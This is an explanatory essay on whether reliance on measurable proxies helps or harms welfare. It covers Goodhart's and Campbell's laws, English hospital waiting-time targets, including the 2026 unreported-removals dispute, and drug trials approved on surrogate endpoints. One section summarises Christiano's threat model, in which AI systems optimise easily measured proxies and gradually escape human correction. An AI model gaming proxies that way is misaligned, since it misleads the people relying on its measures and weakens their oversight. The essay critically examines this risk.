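# Has society's growing reliance on measurable proxies helped or harmed welfare?

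## Measures, targets and the worry about AI

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they value but find harder to measure. Governments, health services and companies now use proxies to guide much of their work. For example, waiting times stand in for good hospital care, test scores for learning, and recorded crimes for safety. Whether this has left people better or worse off is an empirical question. It has become more pressing because developers train AI systems to raise measurable scores, and some researchers fear that such systems will slowly degrade what the scores leave out.

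An everyday example illustrates most of the terms. Suppose an employer wants healthier staff. Health is the underlying outcome, the thing that the proxy stands for. Because health is hard to measure directly, the employer uses daily steps counted by a phone as the proxy, and offers cheaper insurance to anyone who walks 10,000 steps a day. That level is a target, which means that reaching it brings a reward or missing it brings a penalty. Some of the staff will walk more and get fitter. A keen swimmer may switch to walking because the phone does not count lengths. This is effort diversion, a shift of effort from what is not measured to what is. Another employee may attach the phone to a dog. This is gaming, which means raising the number without doing what it should reflect, whether by reclassifying, selecting cases or falsifying. If the swimmer loses strength that the step count does not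 show, there is a hidden loss. To learn whether the scheme worked, the employer would need an independent check, a measure of the underlying outcome that nobody under the target gains by changing, such as blood pressure readings from a doctor with no stake in the scheme. Average health might still improve even if all of these problems occurred.

Historians and critics have described how far government by numbers has spread, and they disagree somewhat about why. Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), traced it to the weak position of officials whose judgement outsiders did not trust, such as the engineers who planned American dams. These officials relied on rules of calculation that looked impartial. Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), described how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and local government. Jerry Muller, in *The Tyranny of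 Metrics* (2018), found the same habits in universities, medicine, policing, the armed forces, business and charity, and was mostly hostile to them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen emphasises communication, as summarised in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*. A grade can be passed between offices and averaged, unlike a teacher's full account of a pupil, and people who work with grades for long enough begin to care about the grades themselves.

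### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known warning about targets began with a failed forecast. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income, prices and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the Bank used his work as one argument for ending its direct ceilings on bank lending. If the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could use those rates to control the amount of money.

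The reform took effect in 1971 and also ended the big banks' agreement on the interest rates they would pay and charge. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England research paper, Graham Hacche compared the predictions of equations fitted to the years before the reform with what happened over the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the prediction was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those the miss was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, a narrower measure, only two misses were that large.

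This happened because the banks used their new freedom to compete for market share, bidding up the interest on deposits while holding down the interest on loans, as Goodhart explains in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014). At times a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another, a practice that officials called the merry-go-round. This increased M3 even though the borrowed money wasn't used to build or buy anything.

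Goodhart noticed that similar equations had broken down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the breakdown was nearly always worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. As Hennessy and Goodhart word it in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

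The old relationship broke down because banks and borrowers changed their behaviour in response to new rules. Nobody needed to falsify anything, and banks were not rewarded for raising M3. Goodhart still holds that much of the growth in M3 was artificial. But the surge in M3 came before a surge in inflation, which peaked above 25 per cent, and he concedes that nearly all British monetarists came away more convinced than before that broad money was the thing to watch. M3 may still have had some value as a warning, even though it no longer fitted the equation.

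Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, came to a harsher view at about the same time. Manheim, in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), credits the two men with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. Campbell's law, quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

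One of Campbell's illustrations was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found that American police were under pressure to raise it. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, since each confession raised the rate. Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. A false confession inflated the clearance rate, earned the burglar an undeserved reduction in sentence, and meant that whoever had committed the other burglary was no longer a suspect.

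The version most people quote comes from Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the inspection and grading of universities, she wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

These are three different claims, though people commonly treat them as one law. Goodhart's is about prediction. A statistical relationship that held while nobody relied on it will tend to fail when a government does, but this does not necessarily leave anyone worse off. Campbell's is about damage, with corruption increasing the more a measure is used. Strathern's leaves out both the statistics and the matter of degree. It is the easiest to remember but, taken literally, it is too strong, because a measure can lose some accuracy and still be useful. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a later entry in a glossary for researchers, also leaves out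 the target, defining the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour.

Only Campbell's version implies harm. Goodhart's and Strathern's could both be true of a measure even in a year when what it measures improves.

### How a target can help and then harm

Two studies of American employment offices, which Campbell also drew on, show how workers respond when they are judged by a number. When managers judged interviewers by how many cases they handled, the interviewers diverted effort from the quality of interviews to the quantity. They rushed, and the interviews did little good. Job placements were closer to the purpose of the office, but when managers counted those instead, staff gamed the measure by selecting cases. They concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

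The standard economic account of effort diversion is the multitask model, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In the model, a worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, and spending time or attention on one task makes it harder to attend to another. The worker does some work on every task even without a bonus. A bonus on the measured tasks increases effort there and draws it away from the rest. So the harder the rest are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be, and in some cases a flat wage is better than any bonus.

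An example simpler than their model illustrates the problem. The value of a worker's day is the square root of the hours spent on measured work plus the square root of the hours spent on unmeasured work, so the first hour on either task adds more than the fifth. With no target, the worker does three hours of each. Under a moderate target, the worker does eight measured hours and two unmeasured, and under a harsh target, ten and none. The last two columns of the table give the result under other assumptions about value.

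| Target | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value: square roots added | Value: hours simply added | Value: the lesser of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 6 | 3 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 10 | 2 |
| Harsh | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 10 | 0 |

The measured score rises from 3 to 8 to 10. Value under the square-root rule rises from 3.46 to 4.24, then falls to 3.16, below where it began. A manager who saw only the score would see improvement at both steps.

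The gain under the moderate target comes entirely from extra work, since the total rises from six hours to ten. The example ignores the four hours of leisure the worker loses. If the total had stayed at six, any move away from three hours on each task would have lowered value. The loss under the harsh target occurs only because the worker almost completely abandons the unmeasured task. With ten hours in all, value does not drop below its starting point until unmeasured work has shrunk to about six minutes, so a harsh target that left half an hour for it would still have been better than no target.

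Much also depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If one kind can fully replace the other, hour for hour, even the harsh target does no harm. If the day's work is only as good as the weaker kind, as when a surgeon operates well but nobody cleans the wound, even the moderate target is a mistake. To judge whether a target does harm, somebody therefore has to look at the unmeasured work as well as the measured score. The model is not a general argument against targets, or against strong ones.

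Gaming a measure can waste effort even when it deceives nobody. Hennessy and Goodhart model people who can alter, at some expense, the information that a statistical formula uses to score them. For example, under their equations a lender's formula might add two points for each unit of some characteristic, which an applicant can inflate at a cost that rises with the square of the inflation. If inflating by a full unit costs two points, the applicant does best to inflate by half a unit, which gains one point and costs half a point. A lender who foresees this subtracts one point from everybody, and the scores are as accurate as before. But each applicant has now spent half a point for nothing, and none of them can stop, because an honest applicant would score a point too low. The correction works only if the lender knows what manipulation costs. Even then, Hennessy and Goodhart find that people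 keep wasting effort on manipulation while the proxy remains accurate.

### Christiano's argument

The worry about AI is that these problems may get worse when systems much better than people at raising numbers are put to work. Its best-known statement is Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay in which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes what he expects if his field fails to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The failure in Part I does not require AI systems to seek influence for themselves, which is the subject of Part II.

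He starts from a difference in how people can learn. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society Bob wants, cannot proceed by trial and error, because no result comes back soon enough to learn from. That person has to understand what makes advice good. Christiano gives five pairs of goals that divide along this line:

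| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what that person knows |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

The goals on the left are already easier to pursue, and institutions already favour them. Christiano thinks machine learning widens the gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies. This increases optimization pressure, which is how hard and how widely a person, institution or machine searches for ways to raise a proxy. People who think and talk about the future they want still have a good deal of power to steer towards it, but their own reasoning counts for less as reasoning honed by trial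 and error gets stronger.

People will try to harness AI by building proxies for what they care about, and the proxies will work for a time and then stop tracking those things. Profit, for instance, tracks what a company does for its customers until manipulating customers and capturing regulators becomes more profitable. A police force that must reduce complaints and make citizens feel safe ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures, and legislators become good at seeming to solve problems.

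Christiano expects that for a while people will notice such failures, improve the proxies and impose restrictions where they find abuse. He is pessimistic about the longer run because he thinks the system will become too complex for human reasoning to repair. People will then leave the repairs to trial and error as well, and that process needs an easily measured goal of its own. Eventually, he thinks, any large attempt at reform will face the combined effort of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

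Christiano calls this course "going out with a whimper", and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. "People really will be getting richer for a while", he writes, and informed observers will honestly disagree about whether the state of the world is good or bad. Many people will have a vague sense of trouble, and some will support populist reforms that mostly fail to address the problem. A country that really slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. The end state is a lock-in, which people can no longer reverse even if they come to regret it.

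Christiano offers little historical evidence for this story, and he says himself that none of the concerns is new. Still, several of its steps concern human institutions, which have a long record. These steps are that institutions favour what they can measure, that proxies under pressure diverge from what they stand for, and that people can repair them for a time. Criminologists have studied one of his five pairs, reported crime against actual crime, for decades. The last step, that repair eventually fails, depends on machines surpassing human reasoning, and the history of hospital targets cannot establish that.

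The remark about riches makes the argument hard to test. If Christiano expects prosperity in the early stages, then rising incomes and better official figures are evidence neither for nor against him, since we would also see them if targets simply worked. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether what the figures are meant to measure improved too, and what happened to the losses.

### Four questions for each case

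Seven cases offer evidence of that kind: waiting-time targets in English hospitals, drugs that regulators approved on laboratory measures, test scores in American schools, reported crime, production records and sales quotas in companies, reported grain output in China before and during the famine of 1959–61, and the engagement and approval scores used to develop social media and chatbots. The same four questions apply to each.

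1. Did the number move? Some targets have no effect even on the proxy, and then there is little to explain.
2. Did the underlying outcome move, on an independent check? A rise in both is the best evidence that a target helped, provided that something else did not cause it.
3. What was lost, and how did it come to light? In Texarkana, around 1970, a school scheme paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. It took an outside evaluator to discover that the contractors had been teaching the answers. Campbell drew a practical lesson from this, that societies should study how such corruption gets exposed and build the means of exposure into their institutions.
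4. Did anyone correct it, and how fast? Christiano's argument turns on this more than on any of the others, because he grants that proxies fail and get repaired, and expects the repairs to stop working.

The cases are here because someone measured the underlying outcome separately from the proxy. They are not a random sample of targets, so we can't use the share that succeeded to estimate how often targets succeed in general. It is also hard to say which way the selection biases the results. Investigators tend to look where they suspect trouble, which would make targets look worse than they are. But places that keep independent records are better able than most to discover and correct a loss, and losses that nobody measured are missing from the list, both of which would make targets look better than they are.

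## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In 2000 the government announced a series of falling limits on how long patients in England could wait for a planned operation, such as a hip replacement. By the end of March 2001, no hospital was to have anyone waiting more than 18 months for admission. The limit then fell in steps of three months, reaching six months in December 2005.

Officials had done little to enforce earlier limits. This time they checked the figures every month and published each hospital's results. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospitals did badly. If their hospitals did well, they gained more freedom to run them and could keep some of any surplus. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, two British scholars of public administration, called the regime "targets and terror" and likened it to the targets that Soviet planners set for factory managers.

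Waiting time is more closely tied to patients' welfare than most proxies are. Someone with a worn-out hip is in pain for every extra month, so a shorter wait helps even if nothing else about the care improves. But hospitals might have shortened waits by neglecting other patients or rushing the ones they treated, and some people might have left the list without getting an operation.

### The comparison with Scotland

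Until 1999, ministers in London set health policy for both England and Scotland. Scotland then gained control of its own health service. Unlike England, it kept a 12-month limit for several years, and it did not publish each hospital's waits or tie managers' jobs to them. Because the transfer of powers had nothing to do with waiting lists, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, treated it as a natural experiment. They took the change in England's waiting times between 1997–99 and 2000–04 and subtracted the change in Scotland's over the same years, to remove the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally.

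The mean wait in England fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, from a starting point of about 94 days. At the 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeds, the relative fall was 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. Much of the 13-day gap came from waits growing longer in Scotland, so the figure overstates how far English waits actually fell. It is an estimate of how much longer English patients would have waited if England had followed the Scottish path.

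This assumes that England would have followed Scotland's path without the targets, which is reasonable because average waits in the two countries had moved in parallel before the regime began, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland later went the same way as Scotland's. Timothy Besley, Bevan and Konrad Burchardi used the same method to compare England with Wales and also found that the English targets shortened waits. Wales had targets too, but little happened to hospitals that missed them. The Auditor General for Wales complained in 2005 that the system in effect rewarded failure.

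Propper and colleagues also looked for effort diversion. A hospital could have shortened its list by putting fewer people on it, sending patients home early, or neglecting emergencies. They found none of these. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland and additions to the list also rose, while they found no effect on emergency admissions or the length of hospital stays. Funding for the English health service also rose in these years, but adjusting for this slightly increased the estimated fall in the mean wait, to 16 days. The extra money may still have helped hospitals reorganise.

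Death rates provided an independent check. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average rate of 1.7 per cent, and deaths after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points, against 15.8 per cent. But when Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with one another, those under more pressure from the target had neither higher nor lower death rates. On this evidence, treated patients came to no measurable harm, but the fall in deaths should not be credited to the targets.

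Propper and colleagues also found some gaming in the same comparison of hospitals. The target covered only patients who were ready for surgery. Staff could suspend patients who were temporarily unfit or unavailable, and the time under suspension did not count. They could also remove patients from the list, for example because the patients had died or gone elsewhere for treatment. The researchers measured pressure as the share of patients on a hospital's list who would pass the limit by the end of the quarter if not treated. For each extra percentage point of pressure, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, but it also removed 14 more and suspended 8 more. A deadline would not make patients ill or unavailable more often, so at least some of these removals and suspensions must have been responses to the target.

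Propper and colleagues conclude that this was either better management of the lists or too rare to affect patients overall. They also concede that their quality measures cover only patients who were treated, which excludes anyone who left the list and never had the operation. Death is also a crude measure of quality in planned surgery, because bad care is more likely to leave patients in pain than to kill them.

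### The four-hour target in emergency departments

Another target from the same programme required emergency departments, from 2004, to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the threshold to 95 per cent in 2010. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the threshold in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average visit. One medical student described a screen on which a patient's name lit up "like a Christmas tree" after three hours.

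*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence on how the four-hour target affected patients. It analyses 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving rises sharply just before the four-hour mark, then falls steeply. More than one in ten left in the last ten minutes before the deadline, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' summary of the research, *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020).

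Gruber and colleagues could not compare these waits with an earlier period, because there are no systematic records from before the target, or with an unaffected group, because the target covered every public hospital in England. Instead, they used the spike to estimate the target's effect. They counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out everything between 180 and 400 minutes. They used the curve across that gap to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. They ended the gap at 400 minutes because at that point the surplus of patients before four hours, relative to the curve, equals the shortage after it. Patients in the gap waited an average of 21 minutes less than the curve implies, a cut of 8 per cent. For those whom the target moved from after four hours to before it, the average cut was 59 minutes.

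Estimating the effect on deaths takes a further step. Patients who stay longest tend to be sicker, so moving some of them to the near side of the deadline would raise the death rate there even if the target made no difference to anyone's health. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculate the death rate that this mixing alone would produce:

*Expected rate = (share who would have left before four hours anyway × their death rate) + (share moved forward × death rate of those who would have left later)*

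Suppose, using invented figures, that three-quarters of the group would have left in time without the target, and that 2 per cent of them die. The remaining quarter left earlier because of the target, and 4 per cent of them would have died without it. If the target had no effect on deaths, the rate for the whole group would be 2.5 per cent. If the actual rate is 2.15 per cent, the target has reduced deaths by 14 per cent.

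Gruber and colleagues found that, among the affected patients, the death rate within 30 days fell by 14 per cent, or about 0.4 percentage points. The death rate within one year fell by 3 per cent, or about 0.3 percentage points, from 9 per cent to 8.7 per cent. The percentage reduction was smaller at one year mainly because far more patients die within a year than within a month, not because the benefit wore off. The IFS estimates that the one-year reduction amounted to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

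The target also distorted medical decisions, as its critics had predicted. The chance of admission to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 per cent, and the extra admissions involved little additional treatment. Many seem to have served mainly to end the patient's measured wait. They raised costs by about £95, or 5 per cent, for each affected patient. Gruber and colleagues estimate the cost of each year of life saved at $43,000, which is around the upper end of what the British health service usually accepts.

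Faster care appears to explain the lower death rate, rather than the extra admissions. Deaths fell more for diagnoses where waiting times fell more. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the effect on deaths was about the same. The gains were largest for conditions where delay is dangerous, such as sepsis and stroke, and there was no effect for several cancers.

These results depend on two main assumptions. The first is that the target did not affect patients who left before three hours. If doctors had neglected them to attend to people close to the deadline, the method would miss the harm. Gruber and colleagues tested for this and found that a queue of patients near four hours delayed new arrivals who were likely to have long stays themselves, but did not particularly delay those likely to leave early. The second assumption is that the patients whom staff hurried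 were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours. If staff had picked the healthier ones, their better health would explain part of the drop in deaths. The hurried patients were of similar age and as likely to have come by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the estimate understate the drop, but they may also have differed in ways that the records do not show.

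A 14 per cent cut in deaths is a large effect for a 21-minute reduction in waiting, and its exact size depends on a curve drawn through a gap of more than three and a half hours. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate covers only what would happen if the government lifted the target while staff, equipment and computer systems stayed as they were. It doesn't show whether emergency care was better in 2012 than before the target existed. Hospitals were also mostly close to the threshold in those years. By December 2019 only 79.8 per cent of patients left within four hours, and the same benefits may not hold when most departments are missing the target.

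### False records and Mid Staffordshire

Spikes at a deadline can also come from the way times are recorded. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of calls about immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood report that some services managed only about 40 per cent in 2000–01. After ministers made the target count heavily in published ratings, the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. But the Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate, found that about a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some services recorded many responses just inside the limit and very few just outside it, whereas accurate records would show a gradual decline from one minute to the next.

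Gruber and colleagues also checked for invented times in the emergency departments by looking at the last digit of each recorded wait, since people who make up times tend to favour certain digits. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1 per cent of records. So although the two spikes look alike, most of the hospital patients did leave sooner, whereas recording a nine-minute ambulance response as eight minutes did not make the ambulance arrive any faster.

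The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The most serious known harm involved accurate figures and came from effort diversion. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result. This was a hidden loss in the strict sense. Death rates would not have shown it, and it came to light only because the hospital kept a separate record of clinical incidents.

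Bevan and Hood argued that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real, because the government relied on the figures without auditing them systematically. They recommended independent audits and some unpredictability in what inspectors would measure, so that managers could not plan around the measures.

The failures at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, are the strongest evidence against the targets. Between 2005 and 2009, patients went without pain relief, food and water, and some lay in soiled bedding. Emergency department nurses testified to intense pressure to meet the four-hour target and to false entries in the records. The nursing regulator later struck off two senior nurses for having staff alter recorded waiting times.

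Robert Francis, the barrister who led two inquiries into the hospital, blamed targets as one cause among several. His 2013 report attributes the failure in part to a board that put waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and the pursuit of foundation status, which gives a trust more independence, ahead of acceptable care. The trust had cut about 150 posts to save £10 million in a single year. Francis also criticised the board for not listening to patients, doctors for not speaking up, and outside bodies for each assuming that another was monitoring the hospital. His 290 recommendations centred on enforceable standards of basic care and left the waiting-time targets in place. Every emergency department in England had the same four-hour target, and few failed as Stafford did, so the target alone is a poor explanation. It probably did most damage where there were too few nurses to meet it safely.

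The correction was slow. Families campaigned for an investigation, and statistics published in 2007 showed more deaths at the hospital than its mix of patients would predict. Even so, the trust won foundation status in February 2008. The Healthcare Commission, a different regulator, opened its investigation the following month and reported a year later. The warnings that mattered came from relatives and death statistics, not from the target regime. Stafford is consistent with the findings on deaths, since an average over 184 departments can improve while patients in one of them suffer badly.

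### The 18-week target in 2026

The targets of 2000 for planned treatment covered only the wait from a specialist's decision to admit a patient to the admission. A later standard covers the whole wait from the family doctor's referral to the start of treatment. It requires 92 per cent of cases on the list to have waited no more than 18 weeks, and the health service has not met it since 2016. The Labour government that took office in 2024 set an interim target of 65 per cent by March 2026. Healthcare Management's *NHS hits interim 18-week waiting target* (2026) reports that the service reached 65.3 per cent that month, with a list more than 312,000 cases shorter than a year before.

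A less familiar number, the count of "unreported removals", jumped in the same month. According to NHS England's *Derived unreported removals*, it is a balancing item. Suppose a hospital starts the month with 1,000 cases, receives 200 referrals and reports 170 cases as complete. It should have 1,030 left. If it reports 995, the 35 unexplained cases are the unreported removals. There are innocent reasons for them. The hospital may have treated a patient but recorded it too late for the monthly return, or it may have found the same referral on the list twice. Patients can also come off the list because they missed a first appointment, or because staff checked whether they still needed treatment, which officials call validation, and removed them.

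According to Newswav's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* (2026), the Press Association counted 351,835 unreported removals in March, up from 261,553 in February and nearly 100,000 above the average for the previous 12 months. Experts quoted in *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* (2026), from HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, attributed most of that month's improvement to the spike. The spike may explain most of the change in the length of the list, but it is doubtful that it explains most of the progress towards the target. The share of cases within 18 weeks rose by 2.7 percentage points in March. On a list of just over seven million, removing an extra 100,000 cases would add about 0.9 points, even if every one of them had waited longer than 18 weeks. Removals could explain most of the rise only if all of March's were counted,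 including the roughly 250,000 that happen in an ordinary month.

Hospitals had a financial reason to check, or "validate", their waiting lists. The details are in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a compilation of ministers' answers that Stuart Andrew, the Conservative health spokesman, sent to the statistics regulator. The government paid £33 for each "clock stop" above an agreed baseline. A clock stop is the recorded end of a wait, whether or not the patient had treatment. Payments came to £32.5 million between April 2025 and March 2026, enough for almost a million extra clock stops if all of it was paid at that rate. Ministers said that the health department did not hold central figures on how many cases validation had removed, and they had not estimated the return on the first round of payments.

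These payments are not a simple explanation for the removals, because some of the cases that validation closes appear in the statistics as completed, and many unreported removals have nothing to do with validation. Still, a hospital gained £33 by closing a case that it might otherwise have left open, whether or not the patient still needed care. Official guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor, and the hospital must write to both the patient and the doctor. Ministers gave no figures on how often hospitals comply.

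Independent analysts had raised the issue before the spike. In *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, an analysis for the Nuffield Trust and the Health Foundation, Watson and Fisher (2025) found that hospitals were completing only 86 cases for every 100 new referrals. At that rate the list should have grown, but it was shrinking because of unreported removals, which averaged about 245,000 a month over the two years to March 2025. They concluded that the care hospitals reported was not enough to explain the fall, and that the public could not tell what the removals represented.

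NHS England replied in HSJ that the fall was due to 2,300 more patients receiving treatment every day than a year earlier, and that validation had a small effect. In June 2026 the health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament that more than 85 per cent of removals result from patient care and that unreported removals have been below their pre-pandemic level, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists*. Her second point is a good one, because before the pandemic, when the list was growing, there were about 281,000 unreported removals a month, or 17 per cent of all removals, compared with 14 per cent since 2021. A steady flow of removals makes a list shorter than it would otherwise be, but cannot by itself turn growth into decline. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* found 4.6 million unreported removals in Labour's first 18 months, against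 4.3 million in the 18 months before. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* noted that removals were not unusually high in November 2025, when the list fell by 87,000.

The minister's first point is weaker, because a "completed" case need not involve treatment. The category includes patients who declined an operation, patients whom doctors decided to monitor or not to treat, and patients who died while waiting. Among cases with a recorded reason in 2025, NHS England found that treatment had started in 50 per cent of completed cases and 49 per cent of unreported removals. This suggests that unreported removals are mostly no worse than reported ones. It also means that about half of the departures in both groups happened for reasons other than treatment starting. The figures for unreported removals are based on 113,000 records, less than half the number in an ordinary month,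 and hospitals that record a reason may not be typical.

The improvement did not continue after the deadline. HSJ (2026) found that 21 trusts made their whole gain for the year in March. The list grew in April, according to Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026), which put the extra money for the final push at over £100 million. By September, RCS England (2026), the surgeons' professional body, was reporting that cases waiting more than a year had risen for four months in a row and were 17 per cent above their March level.

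None of these figures is an independent check on patients' health. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) replied to Andrew in July that the published statistics do not clearly distinguish patients who have had treatment from those who left the list without it. They also do not identify people who return to a list after removal. Because they count cases, and one patient may have several, they cannot be used to follow individual patients. NHS England has begun to publish the number of unreported removals and planned to study the reasons for them in summer and autumn 2026. Knowing the reasons would help to separate tidying the lists from gaming the target. To find out whether anyone came to harm, researchers would have to trace the people who left without treatment and see how many still needed it. Propper and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in the evidence in 2008.

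## Drugs approved on laboratory measures

A clinical trial is designed to follow everyone who enters it, so drug researchers, unlike analysts of English waiting lists, usually know what happened to their patients.

The proxies here are surrogate endpoints. According to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, defines a surrogate endpoint as a marker that predicts benefit to patients but does not directly measure it. Examples are heart rhythm, blood cholesterol and tumour size on a scan. Patients want to live longer or feel better, but detecting a difference in deaths can take thousands of people and several years, whereas a blood value can change within weeks. If a regulator will license a drug for improving the surrogate, the surrogate becomes a target for the drug's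 maker.

Randomised trials make this the most informative of the seven cases. Researchers assign patients by chance to a drug or to a comparison treatment, often a placebo, so the groups differ on average only in their treatment. Researchers who record both the surrogate and deaths can measure the drug's effect on each in the same patients. The studies of English hospitals had no random assignment.

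### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

In the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors, and they had good reasons. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and extra beats can then turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is usually fatal without immediate treatment, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. Patients with extra beats were also more likely to die, according to *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991). But nobody had shown that suppressing the beats would save lives.

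The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987 to find out. Its patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those who responded were randomised, according to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Everyone assigned to a drug was therefore someone whose extra beats it could suppress, which made the trial an unusually clean test.

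In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The researchers could not say how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

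*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, that also ended early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against applying CAST's result to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial did not study. But the trial did overturn a common practice in treating survivors of heart attacks. Doctors had been prescribing such drugs outside trials, where nobody was comparing deaths, so the harm must have extended well beyond the people enrolled in CAST.

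### HDL cholesterol and blood sugar

People with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL far more than existing medicines did. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients with heart disease or diabetes took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. HDL rose by 72 per cent in the torcetrapib group, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, and LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, fell by about a quarter. But 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 of those on atorvastatin alone. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events were also 1.2 percentage points more common in the torcetrapib group, as *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports. The trial stopped in December 2006, after patients had been followed for a median of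 550 days.

One suspected cause of torcetrapib's harm was a rise in blood pressure. In an earlier trial with 900 patients, the drug had raised blood pressure by 2.8 millimetres of mercury and had not slowed the thickening of neck arteries, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. But *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that dalcetrapib, a related drug, did not raise blood pressure and still failed to reduce deaths from heart disease. Raising HDL probably does little good in itself, and side effects may explain why torcetrapib did harm. This fits a later trial of a third such drug, anacetrapib, which roughly doubled HDL but cut major coronary events by only 9 per cent, about the reduction expected from its effect on LDL.

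Pfizer ran the trial before it had approval to sell torcetrapib, and then abandoned the drug. The harm was therefore confined to people in trials, unlike the harm from the heart-rhythm drugs.

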